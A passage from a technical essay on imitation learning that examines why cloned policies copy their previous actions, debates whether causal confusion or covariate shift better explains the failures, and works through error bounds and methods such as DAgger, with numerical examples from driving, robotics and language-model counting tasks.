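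When the policy sometimes misreads the light, however, it can learn to copy the previous action without any bias. On average it misreads 19.8 of the 990 ordinary frames, and in these the reading contradicts the previous action. It correctly reads 9.8 of the 10 frames in which the light has changed. So the reading and the previous action disagree in 29.6 frames, and the previous action is right in 19.8 of them, or 67%. The policy therefore predicts the expert best by copying the previous action whenever the two disagree. Remembering earlier readings wouldn't help if the light changes at unpredictable times, because the expert's previous action already shows what colour the light was.

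More generally, let c be the share of frames in which the light has just changed and ε the share that the policy misreads. Copying beats obeying the light whenever ε is greater than c, and c shrinks as the frame rate rises. At ten times the frame rate, the policy would have to misread fewer than one frame in 1,000 for obeying the light to be the better rule, which is difficult for a camera system at night or in rain.

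The advantage disappears when the policy drives the car, because the previous action is then the policy's own. A policy that followed the imperfect reading would still be right 98% of the time.

### Which condition fits the experiments?

The robot that chose a bag by camera angle could have fit its training data equally well by following the instruction, because the two always agreed. Some bias must have led it to use the angle, just as some bias must have determined which feature was used in the tests with coloured shapes.

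Most of the copycat experiments look more like the misread light. Policies given the previous action in Pong, or the car's recent path in Grand Theft Auto, had lower held-out loss than policies without this information. The extra information could not have lowered the loss if the networks had already learned to predict the expert perfectly from the other inputs.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, the simulated robots' experts trained with full information, including velocities, but the imitators saw only joint positions. In Hopper, the copycat's mean squared error on held-out expert data was 0.00089. Training that removed surplus information about the previous action raised the error more than tenfold, to 0.00948, but it also raised the average reward from 293 to 683. The expert for Lee's drone also had information that the policy could not see.

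Lower held-out loss is not conclusive, though. The previous action will lower the loss for a network with a dirty camera, but also for one that hasn't yet learned to read a clearly visible light. The difference is that more training data should help the second network do without copying the previous action.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make this idea quantitative. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule's total cost after N examples is

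(bits needed to describe the rule) + N × (bits needed to correct its predictions on each example).

The total description is shorter with a simple but inaccurate rule when N is small, and with a complex but accurate rule when N is large. The two totals are equal when N is the difference between the rules' description lengths divided by the difference between the lengths of the corrections they need per example.

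In the traffic-light example, copying the previous action is right 99% of the time, and correcting its errors takes about 0.08 bits per frame. If the policy can read the light perfectly, obeying it needs no corrections. Suppose the rule for obeying the light takes 500 more bits to describe than copying does. Obeying then gives the shorter total description after about 500/0.08, or roughly 6,200 frames, so more data will stop the copying. If the policy misreads the light in 2% of frames, correcting the errors from obeying its readings takes about 0.14 bits per frame, so copying gives the shorter total description at every size of dataset. With enough data the network would use the light to adjust its confidence, but when the light conflicts with the previous action, it would still assign the previous action a higher probability.

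Marty and colleagues tested their theory by having networks sort handwritten digits into low and high. Each digit also had a colour, which was an easy but imperfect clue. In some tests, the image also had a small pattern at its edge, which was a very good clue but required the network to memorise many patterns. With more data, networks switched from using the colour to using the digit's shape, and in the tests with patterns they later switched from the shape to the patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data can therefore remove one shortcut and introduce another, if the second predicts the labels better than the intended feature.

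The effect of more data is thus a useful clue to why a policy copies, but the evidence from imitation learning is mixed. With enough recordings, some of de Haan and colleagues' imitators overcame the misleading cue, as we'd expect if they had started with a bias towards simple rules, but others never did. In Codevilla and colleagues' experiments, more training data left more cars stuck, which such a bias would not predict, though the extra hours were mostly ordinary driving.

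A more direct test would measure how much more a policy relies on its previous action than an optimal predictor would, as Hermann and colleagues did for images. None of the copycat studies described here made that comparison. Simplicity bias is a good explanation for the robots that followed the camera angle, but it remains unproven for most copycat policies, which may copy because that is the most accurate way to predict the expert.

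This doesn't neatly separate imitation from image classification either. Training also favored the shortcut in the pneumonia classifier, because identifying the hospital helped with a diagnosis that the classifier couldn't make reliably from the lungs.

### Simple in what sense?

If networks copy because copying is simple, forcing them to be simpler should make the problem worse. In one experiment in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, it reduced the problem. The experiment placed an information bottleneck between the part of the network that processes observations and the part that chooses the action. The first part passes on a noisy summary, and training penalizes each bit of information that gets through.

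The table gives the average reward per episode for ordinary imitators that saw two observations and for imitators that also had the bottleneck but none of the paper's other remedies.

| Task | Ordinary imitator | With the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,030 |
| Hopper | 293 | 473 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 638 |
| Reacher | −64 | −70 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 962 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,260 |

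Rewards rose in every task except Reacher. The paper's explanation is that penalising the length of the summary encourages the network to leave out information it doesn't need, including surplus detail about the previous action.

Copying the previous action is a very simple rule, but its input can contain a lot of information. A walking robot's previous action is a set of precise forces at several joints, which takes many bits to pass through the network. Shah and colleagues and Wen and colleagues measure how simple the function is, while the bottleneck limits how much information the function receives. The two measures would agree for a driver who only brakes or accelerates, because the previous action is a single bit.

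The experiment isn't decisive, since the noise in the bottleneck may have improved the policies for reasons unrelated to copying. The paper measured how predictable the actions became only for its full method, which also used adversarial training, so we don't know how much copying the bottleneck alone removed. Still, the result shows that "networks prefer simple solutions" is too vague to predict whether a policy will copy, because the prediction depends on which kind of simplicity the training favours.

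### When the objective itself contains the shortcut

Guo and colleagues describe a form of causal confusion that can arise without a simplicity bias. They study residual imitation, in which a small network, the residual head, learns to correct a large, fixed robot policy. When the robot is about to make a mistake, a human operator takes over. If the fixed policy proposed action b and the operator performed action h, the head trains on the difference, h − b. When the robot later operates, it adds the head's correction to the fixed policy's proposed action.

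It seems natural to let the head see b, the action it is supposed to correct. Guo and colleagues prove that this defeats the purpose. If the head outputs Δ, its error is

Δ − (h − b) = (b + Δ) − h.

The right-hand side is the error of an ordinary cloned policy that outputs b + Δ and is trained to match the operator. Because the head receives b as input, it can turn any cloned policy into a correction by subtracting b from that policy's output, and adding b turns any correction back into a cloned policy. The two training problems therefore have the same best solutions and the same lowest loss.

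Suppose the fixed policy proposes moving 8 mm and the operator moves 10 mm. The intended head would detect that the gripper is slightly off and output 2 mm. The head that sees b can instead predict the operator's full 10 mm from the camera images and subtract the 8 mm. The fixed policy's contribution then cancels out, and a small network has to learn the whole task from a few corrections.

In residual imitation, b is part of the label by construction, whereas the previous action in a copycat policy only happens to predict the label. Guo and colleagues conclude that the shortcut solves the training problem exactly and that no amount of data removes it. Their remedy is to give the head the images, the robot's state, and the size of the proposed movement, but not the proposed action itself. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the fixed policy alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding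 a head that received the proposed action lowered this to 40.0%, while adding a head without that input raised it to 95.0%.

The theorem doesn't show that the shortcut must fail, however. The shortcut's ideal solution reproduces the operator's action, so a head with enough capacity and enough corrections would do well even though it still cancelled the fixed policy. The correct value of h − b also depends on b, so it's debatable whether a head that uses b has confused a cause with something else. A preference for simple functions can't explain why the head ends up predicting the operator's whole action, because although subtracting b is easy, predicting the whole action is much harder than making a small correction.

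## Is the problem one of causation or of a shift in the data?

A preference for easy cues does no harm while the cues keep working. The second explanation for both failures is that the cue predicts well only on the training distribution. Grass predicts "cow" until the cow is photographed on a beach, and the brake light predicts braking until the network controls the brake. Hardly anyone disputes this explanation, but researchers disagree about whether causal language adds anything to it in imitation learning, or whether the failure is an ordinary shift in the data.

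### The causal graph of imitation

De Haan and colleagues explain the brake light example with a graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it influences. The confounder Z, consisting of the previous state and action, has arrows to every part of the current observation X, but only the real causes in X have arrows to the expert's action A.

The notation do(X = x) denotes an intervention that sets the observation to x. The intervention deletes every arrow into X in the graph, so the past no longer determines what the expert sees, but it keeps the arrows from X to A. P(A | do(X = x)) is the probability that the expert takes each action when someone sets the observation to x. De Haan and colleagues treat any shift in the states a policy encounters as such an intervention, so they want a policy to get these probabilities right for every x.

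They prove that a learner can match the expert's response to every possible setting of X only if its graph has the same arrows as the expert's, provided that no two influences cancel out. This is because once the arrows into X are gone, an input can be related to the action only through an arrow of its own.

However, a driving policy doesn't need to be robust to arbitrary interventions. Suppose a policy would swerve if the dashboard clock showed 25:00. Its causal graph has an arrow from the clock to the steering that the expert's graph lacks, but this will never make it drive badly, because the clock never shows 25:00.

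The theorem also gives no method for finding the graph. Standard algorithms for inferring causes from recordings would check whether an input provides extra information about the action once Z is known. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues found that the two real causes provide only 0.013 and 0.019 extra bits, while the misleading previous action provides 0.027. Such an algorithm would classify none of the three as a cause. The real causes, the car's position and velocity, add so little because they follow exactly from the previous state and action. De Haan and colleagues conclude that recordings aren't enough here, and that the learner has to act in the environment or query the expert.

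### Is anything confounded?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that imitators latch on to their previous actions but reject the causal diagnosis. In de Haan's experiments, they point out, all the variables are observed. In that case

P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s),

which means that watching the expert in state s gives the same answer as putting the expert there. Given unlimited data and full support (every state has some chance of appearing in the recordings), behavioral cloning finds the expert's policy. Spencer and colleagues therefore blame the failures on too little data, or on a model too restricted to represent the expert. The learner's remaining errors then concentrate where a highly predictive input stops being reliable, which happens once the learner's own actions determine that input. On this view, the problem is covariate shift.

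In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) prove that cloning matches the expert's performance if the imitator observes every direct cause of the expert's actions and there are no hidden common causes. This result supports the objection, although they work in the causal tradition.

The hypothetical brake-light recording, with ten stops of 30 frames each, helps show what the two groups disagree about. Suppose the driver brakes exactly when there is a hazard.

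| What the frame shows | Number of frames | Does the driver brake? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, light on | 290 | Yes |
| Hazard, light off | 10 | Yes |
| No hazard, light on | 10 | No |
| No hazard, light off | 690 | No |

The driver brakes in 290 (97%) of the 300 frames in which the light is on. If someone switched the light on in randomly chosen frames, the driver would brake in about 30% of them. So for the light alone, observing and intervening give very different results, as de Haan and colleagues say.

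But the network also receives the view of the road. Given that view, observing the light and intervening on it lead to the same prediction, because the driver brakes for a hazard whatever the light shows. Spencer and colleagues are therefore right that the full observation has no confounding problem. The 20 frames in which the light and the hazard don't match show which rule is correct, and a network that learned properly from enough such frames would drive well without any notion of cause.

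They also have some experimental support. They trained imitators on 25 expert runs in each of seven simulated tasks, with and without the previous action as an extra input. In MountainCar, the average reward was −105.4 with the previous action and −107.8 without it, compared with −99.6 for the expert. In CartPole, both imitators got the maximum score. The average was 13% lower with the extra input in Ant and 17% lower in Walker2d, but the results in those tasks varied by more than that.

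Spencer and colleagues report that stronger optimisation and different networks gave reasonable results where de Haan's imitators had done badly. However, their comparison includes only one of de Haan's five tasks, MountainCar, and none of the video games. The results show that a visible previous action need not cause failure, but not that good training would have prevented failure in Pong.

### When some combinations never occur

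The condition of full support matters because more data may not help without it. Suppose an engineer cleans the brake-light recording by deleting every frame in which the driver has just pressed or released the pedal. This removes the 20 frames in which the light and the hazard disagree. "Brake for a hazard" and "brake if the light is on" now both fit the data perfectly, and a million more frames prepared in the same way wouldn't help choose between them.

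The first time this policy encounters a pedestrian, the light is off. The training data never include a pedestrian with the light off, so P(a | s) is undefined for this input, but P(a | do(s)) is defined because the driver would brake. The causal account adds an explanation of why one of two equally accurate rules is right in situations the recordings don't cover.

Spencer and colleagues could reply that their claim assumed full support, so this case is no counterexample. That's true, but the assumption limits how much the claim explains. An engineer who knows only that the data have shifted can't tell which rule to prefer. But an engineer who draws the causal graph must already know that the light doesn't influence the driver, which can't be learned from the cleaned recording.

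Robot demonstrations often have gaps like this. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) consider a person teaching a robot arm to fetch a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The demonstrations fit both "reach for the cup" and "reach for the place beside the bowl". When the group tried existing methods on a task of this kind, the robot could learn to focus on the bowl and then fail when the bowl was gone. They resolve the ambiguity by having the person put physical markers on the objects that matter and describe the task in words, which gives the robot causal information that its camera can't supply.

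The cup and cow examples are alike in this respect. If no training photograph shows a cow on sand, the photographs can't establish how to label such a cow, and someone has to supply the label from outside the data. Causal knowledge is equally useful in both fields when the data lacks some combinations.

### When the expert sees something the imitator cannot

In the cases so far, the imitator could observe everything that influenced the expert. Spencer and colleagues concede that if a cause were hidden from the imitator, cloning could do badly even with unlimited data. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) also treats hidden causes as a separate problem from the brake light. The imitator in de Haan's problem sees what the expert sees but doesn't know which parts matter, whereas an imitator facing a hidden cause can't see one of the parts that matter.

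Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of learning to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows each car's speed and position but not the tail lights, which the drivers used. In their simplest version, the car in front slows down half the time, and the expert, driving behind it, accelerates only when it isn't slowing. The reward is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, so the expert always gets 1.

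An imitator that can't see the tail light learns that drivers accelerate half the time. It matches this frequency exactly by accelerating at random, and earns 0.5 on average. Neither more footage nor a larger network would help.

Zhang and colleagues give an exact condition for when imitation can succeed. They start from a causal graph that includes the reward, which the imitator doesn't observe, and remove the arrows that leave the action. If some set of observed inputs blocks every remaining connection between the action and the reward, an imitator that copies the expert's response to those inputs will do as well as the expert. If no such set exists, the graph alone can't guarantee success for any policy. There is no such set when the tail light is hidden, because the light influences the driver's action and also determines which action is right. If it influenced the driver but not the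 reward, cloning would be safe.

Some of the dispute arises because the two groups use "confounder" differently. De Haan uses it for a common cause of a misleading input and the expert's action, while Zhang uses it for a hidden common cause of the expert's action and its outcome. Spencer and colleagues are right that de Haan's experiments contain no hidden confounder, but the earlier graph accounts for the correlation between the brake light and braking without one.

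### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A hidden cause can also make an imitator misinterpret its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

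In these records, every opened box contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, although only an informed person's choice would be. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which provide information about their effects but not about the hidden facts that guided the expert. The model then correctly predicts a one-half probability of finding the prize.

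If the model's observations include the prize's location, the delusion disappears, because the model's choice then adds no information about where the prize is. The same is true if the location can be inferred from other observations.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) extends this to repeated decisions. In the paper's test, one of five levers is correct throughout an episode. The expert knows which one but sometimes pulls another by mistake. Each pull produces a "right" or "wrong" signal, which is sometimes false. The imitator sees the history of pulls and signals but is never told the correct lever.

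For example, suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the signal is accurate 80% of the time. The imitator chooses its first lever at random, pulls lever 1, and gets the signal "wrong". The table compares two ways to work out whether lever 1 is correct despite the signal.

| | Weight for lever 1 | Weight for each other lever | Probability that lever 1 is correct |
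|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the pull as the expert's | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02 | 0.18/0.26 = 69% |
| Treat the pull as an intervention | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2/3.4 = 6% |

The pull was random, so 6% is the right answer. A cloned policy uses the 69%, because an expert made every pull in its training data. It therefore pulls lever 1 again with a probability of 63%. If it does and the signal is "wrong" again, the policy's estimate rises to 95%. The estimate rises despite each "wrong" signal because each pull of lever 1 multiplies its odds over any other lever by 36, while the signal divides them by only 4.

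Cloning can succeed with a better signal. If the signal were correct 99% of the time, "wrong" would divide the odds by 99, which would more than cancel the factor of 36. A less reliable expert would also help, because a pull by someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by only 6.

Swamy and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 2,000 steps. The cloned imitator did as well as the expert at some error rates, but a slight change in either rate could make it pick a random lever and keep pulling it, which succeeds in one episode out of five. An imitator that treated its own pulls as interventions matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information.

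Both imitators calculated their probabilities exactly from the true error rates, so neither a shortage of data nor a restricted model can explain the difference. An expert who sometimes pulls the wrong lever also eventually produces every possible history. The test therefore meets all of Spencer's conditions for successful cloning except that the imitator can't see the correct lever.

Swamy and colleagues still describe the result as covariate shift, but strictly it isn't, at least for the inputs that the imitator receives, because under covariate shift the correct response to each input stays the same. When the input "pulled lever 1, signal wrong" occurs in the expert's records, the expert pulls lever 1 next in 63% of cases. When it occurs after the imitator's random first pull, an expert who took over would pull lever 1 in only 8% of cases. The correct response to the same input therefore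 depends on who made the pull. The term would fit if the hidden lever counted as part of the input, but that means bringing in the hidden cause.

This applies to many copycat policies. When a driving policy sometimes misreads the traffic light, the light's true colour is hidden from it but was known to the expert. The expert's previous action is good evidence of that colour, which is why copying it predicted the 1,000-frame recording so well, but the policy's own previous action gives no information about the colour beyond what the policy had already seen. The expert for Lee's drone also knew the position of every tree. Causal language is most useful in cases like these, which may be more typical of real systems than the fully observed tasks that started the dispute.

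### Should an imitator use only the expert's real causes?

De Haan and colleagues recommend that a policy rely solely on the true causes of the expert's actions. That is good advice when the policy can observe all of those causes, but it may not be when some are hidden. Kaddour and colleagues mention that human drivers respond to horns and screeching tyres, while many self-driving cars use only cameras or lidar. Suppose a driver hears a siren and pulls over, as do the cars nearby. The other cars didn't cause the driver's decision, but a policy without audio input would benefit from using their movement as a cue.

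Bareinboim and colleagues tested this on several graphs, with 10,000 randomly generated causal models for each. In one graph, an imitator that used only the observed direct causes of each action missed the expert's average performance by 0.20%, compared with 0.05% for an imitator that used every observed input. In another graph, the imitator that used every input did worse, missing by 0.13% compared with 0.05% for the one that used only direct causes. Selecting inputs with a version of Zhang's condition gave errors of about 0.04–0.05% in both graphs. These differences are small and vary a lot between models, but they show that neither using every input nor using only the direct causes is always best.

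*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes an input that an imitator should ignore although it contains useful information. A simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze while a hidden wind pushes it. The expert observes which way the robot is facing, while the imitator instead observes a compass whose reading depends on both the robot's direction and the wind. In training, the reading correlates with the expert's turns, though it neither causes nor records them. When the wind changes, an imitator that relies on the compass steers into walls.

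Across the group's tasks, methods that ignored the causal structure had success rates near zero, while its two new methods averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate. The group designed these environments to contain hidden confounders and gave its own methods the causal graph, so the gap shows how much knowing the graph can help. An engineer with a real robot would first have to work out the causal structure, such as the wind's effect on the compass.

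Some causes are hidden from both the imitator and the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates these from those hidden only from the imitator. For instance, a steady wind may push a quadcopter off the heading its pilot intended. The recording shows the actual heading, and an imitator that copies it fails because it reproduces drift the pilot never chose, even on a calm day.

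### Does "spurious" mean the same in each case?

Researchers call grass, brake lights and previous actions spurious cues, but each comes to accompany the correct output in a different way.

| Cue | Why it accompanies the correct output | Would changing only the cue change the correct output? | Do the learner's outputs affect the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass behind a cow | Cows live in pastures | No | No |
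| Bowl beside a cup | The teacher always put them together | No | Not before the robot moves |
| Brake light | Earlier braking switched it on, and hazards last for many frames | No | Yes |
| Compass in the wind | It depends on the robot's direction, which also guides the expert | No | Yes |
| Previous action of an expert who avoids jerky control | It partly determines the next action | Yes | Yes |

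"Spurious" has two common definitions. Kaddour and colleagues call an association spurious when it comes from a common cause rather than from one variable's effect on the other. Mucsányi and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it no longer holds in deployment.

Grass meets both definitions. A label in a training set also records a person's choice. Someone looked at a photograph and chose "cow", and would have chosen the same word if the animal had been standing on sand. Kaddour and colleagues use a diagram like this for image classification, in which the content of an image causes the label and its style does not. On this view, an image classifier imitates the people who labelled its training images, and the grass does not influence their choices, just as the brake light does not influence the driver's.

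The brake light also meets both definitions, although here the network itself breaks the correlation.

The cars pulling over for a siren meet only the causal definition. They didn't influence the driver, but their behaviour will remain a good sign of a siren as long as other drivers can hear it.

The previous action is the hardest case. Spencer and colleagues note that a policy often has to depend on past actions to control a machine smoothly. Suppose an expert turns the steering wheel one-fifth of the way towards the desired angle at each step:

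new angle = 0.8 × previous angle + 0.2 × desired angle.

Here the previous action causes the next one. If someone moved the wheel by hand, the expert's next action would change. The association isn't spurious in the causal sense, and it still holds when the policy takes over, because the formula still gives the right response to any previous angle.

A policy can still fail by giving the previous action too much weight. Suppose it learns weights of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of the expert's 0.8 and 0.2. On a long straight road the two formulas give nearly the same steering angles, so the policy's held-out error is low. But when the desired angle changes from 0 to 10 degrees, the expert reaches 8.9 degrees after ten steps, while the policy reaches only about 1.0.

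This policy has the same causal graph as the expert, with one arrow from the previous angle and one from the desired angle. De Haan's definition of causal misidentification doesn't cover it, because the policy uses the correct causes and only weights them incorrectly. Removing the previous angle from the input would be the wrong remedy, because the policy could then steer as smoothly as the expert only if it could get the wheel's angle from another source.

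## What changes when a policy's errors become its later inputs?

A driving policy that repeats its previous action can fail even on the same road, under the same traffic lights, where the expert drove, because its own errors change its inputs. Once it brakes at the wrong moment, its next input includes a wrong previous action, which the expert's records never contained. By contrast, a classifier's shortcut is exposed only when something other than the classifier changes its inputs.

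A policy that copies its previous action also perpetuates its errors, because each action becomes an input to the next decision. Once the policy is driving, its previous action no longer predicts what the expert would do, but it perfectly predicts what the policy will do. A classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them also keeps relying on grass after the photographs change, but its answers don't affect what appears in the next photograph.

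### The recovery rate

Suppose a policy errs with probability e after a correct action and recovers with probability r after a wrong one. Over a long run, it must start being wrong as often as it stops, so if w is the share of steps on which it is wrong,

(1 − w)e = wr, which gives w = e/(e + r).

For example, a policy might always copy its previous action at traffic lights that change every 200 frames on average. On the expert's recordings, it is wrong only when the light has just changed, so e = 0.005. When it drives, it repeats its first action forever, so if it starts stopped at a red light, it never moves. It is then wrong whenever the light is green. Each green light lasts 200 frames on average, so r is also 0.005, and the policy is wrong 50% of the time.

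Another policy might have the same e but respond to the light half the time after a wrong action. With r = 0.5, it is wrong only about 1% of the time.

Both policies have a held-out error of 0.5%. If the expert never errs, the previous action in the records is always correct, so a held-out test measures e but not r. Behavioral cloning doesn't push r up either, because what the policy would do after a wrong action doesn't affect the training loss.

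An ordinary image classifier fits the same formula. Its chance of being right about the next image doesn't depend on whether it was right about the last one, so r = 1 − e and the share of errors is e. The table gives the expected number of errors for e = 0.005, starting after a correct action.

| Steps | No feedback (r = 0.995) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
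| 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 9.9 | 450.5 |

A model that makes no errors on its own can still fail to recover from one placed in its context, as Serval (2026) found in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model that in this test answered without reasoning first, numbered the records in a list. It could see its own earlier answers, and it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in its past answers by 10. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number, and the offset was still there 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

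On its own, this model had an e and an r close to zero, but a small change was enough to make it fail. Inserting irrelevant text before each record caused at least one numbering error in every run, and on one of the two machines Serval used, 5,072 of 8,000 lines then had the wrong number.

### Quadratic and linear bounds

How bad can this get in general? Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of running policy π for T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let π* be the expert. If π disagrees with the expert with probability e in the states the expert visits, then

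J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²e.

Until its first mistake, the policy is in states the expert might have visited, so the chance of at least one mistake in T steps is at most Te. After that mistake, it may reach states the expert never visited, where its error rate could be anything. But the rest of the run can add at most T to the total cost, so the expected added cost is at most Te × T = T²e.

No general bound can grow more slowly than T², because some policies' errors do grow that fast. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and that formula gives exactly the last column of the table above. Over 100 steps, the bound allows 50 extra errors, and the copying policy makes 18.6.

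A different bound applies if we measure the policy's error in the states that it reaches itself. Call this error e_own. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTe_own,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For T = 100 and an error of 0.001, the quadratic bound is 10, while the linear bound is 0.1 if u = 1.

The two errors in this comparison come from different states, which makes it easy to misread. The copying policy disagrees with the expert in 0.5% of the expert's states but in 18.6% of its own over the first 100 steps. Putting 0.186 into the linear bound gives 18.6 errors, which is no improvement. The linear bound helps only if some training method finds a policy with a low error in its own states.

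It also requires that mistakes be recoverable. If cost means disagreeing with the expert, u is at most 1. If each step off the route counts as a cost, a missed turning that takes the expert ten steps to undo gives u = 10, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 1. If the mistake can't be undone, as when the car drives off a bridge, every remaining step is costly, so u is about T and the bound is quadratic in T again. Spencer and colleagues construct small examples of this kind in which even DAgger can do no better than T²e.

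### How DAgger works

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed for finding such a policy:

1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the correct action.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

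After several rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation. In early rounds the expert can also control some steps, so a poor policy doesn't fill the collection with states a better one would never reach.

In the traffic-light example, suppose the collection starts with 1,000 frames of expert driving. Copying the previous action is right in 995 of them, so it beats a policy that reads the light but misreads it in 2% of frames. The copying policy then stays stopped at a light for another 1,000 frames, half of them green, and the expert labels the green ones "throttle". Copying is now right in 1,495 of 2,000 frames, or about 75%, while reading the light is still right in 98%. The collection now includes wrong previous actions paired with the correct responses, so DAgger has made r part of the training loss.

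Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies has an error in its own states close to the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and neural networks generally don't satisfy this. It also doesn't guarantee that the best policy's error is low. If no available policy can respond as the expert does in those states, DAgger can't find one. That seems to have happened with Lee's drone, whose expert responded to trees outside the camera's view.

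### Correcting the shift without the expert

People can find it hard to label states for DAgger, because they must say how they would steer a car while someone or something else is steering it. Spencer and colleagues therefore ask when recordings are enough, and distinguish three regimes.

In the easy regime, the available policies include the expert's, so with enough data, cloning drives e towards zero and no errors are left to compound. In the hard regime, no available policy matches the expert, and the learner's errors take it to states the expert never visits. The quadratic bound then applies to cloning, and the learner has to consult the expert.

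Between these is what Spencer and colleagues call the Goldilocks regime. No available policy matches the expert here either, but the expert visits every state that the learner visits, if only rarely. To measure this, they use the density ratio,

ρ_learner(s)/ρ_expert(s),

which is how often the learner reaches state s divided by how often the expert does. If this ratio is never more than C, the excess cost of cloning is at most TCue, or T²e if that is smaller.

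To see the ratio's effect in the brake-light recording, suppose network A starts driving with the light off and so never brakes, while hazards appear as often as before.

| What the frame shows | Frames when the expert drives | Frames when network A drives | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard, light on | 290 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazard, light off | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| No hazard, light on | 10 | 0 | 0 |
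| No hazard, light off | 690 | 700 | 1.01 |

The rule "brake if the light is on" makes 20 errors in the expert's 1,000 frames. Weighting each frame by its density ratio makes the ten frames with a hazard and no light count as 300. The rule's error then rises from 2% to 30%, its true error on the road, and "brake for a hazard" becomes the much better rule.

A simulator makes this correction possible, because it can show which states the learner reaches without requiring new expert labels. Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE, runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates the ratios, and retrains on the reweighted recordings. The new policy reaches different states, so the cycle has to repeat. If the remaining weighted error is e and the estimated ratios are off by γ on average, the excess cost is at most uT(e + γ), which is linear in T.

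In the example, ten frames carry 30% of the total weight, so a few odd frames could have a large effect. Spencer and colleagues therefore suggest shrinking the ratios towards 1. If an engineer deletes those ten frames, the ratio becomes infinite and no weighting can replace them. The paper has no experiments in which ALICE beats ordinary cloning. On the standard benchmarks, cloning already performed so close to the expert that there was little left to improve.

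### Must errors grow with the square of the horizon?

The quadratic bound takes the error per step as given, but an engineer is more likely to ask how many demonstrations a longer task needs. Suppose there are n demonstrations and a finite set Π of candidate policies. Ignoring constants, the older analysis puts the error per step at log|Π|/n, so the excess cost is T² log|Π|/n. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for discrete actions, has an excess cost of only T log|Π|/n, so a longer task can need far fewer demonstrations than the older analysis suggests.

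The improvement comes from analysing whole runs. The logarithmic loss, summed over a demonstration, measures how improbable the expert's entire sequence of actions is under the policy. Minimising it therefore limits the chance of any mistake during a run to about log|Π|/n, and a run that contains a mistake loses at most T. In the earlier example, the policy would make a first error so rarely that its recovery rate would hardly matter.

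For this to hold, Π must include the expert's policy, the expert must always do the same thing in the same state, and a single policy must cover every time step. If the engineer trains a separate policy for each step, the T² factor returns. When the result holds, methods that consult the expert can't improve on it without further assumptions. Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Lengthening the task didn't increase the imitators' loss relative to the expert once rewards were on a common scale.

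The assumption that Π includes the expert's policy often fails for copycat policies, because the expert saw something they can't. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, comparing policies by the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, over entire runs. Even if the best available policy is within ε² of the expert, cloning can choose one whose distance is of order Tε². Any other loss that adds up errors step by step can have the same problem. A different estimator avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical.

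Continuous actions cause another difficulty. A policy can match "brake" exactly, but it will almost never match a steering angle exactly, so it makes at least a tiny error at almost every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves and the expert's behaviour is smooth and predictable.

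Their proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart from the recordings. Each system has an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that fits the recordings therefore risks amplifying its own deviations in one of the systems. If each response made a deviation 10% larger, a 1 mm error would grow to nearly 14 m after 100 steps.

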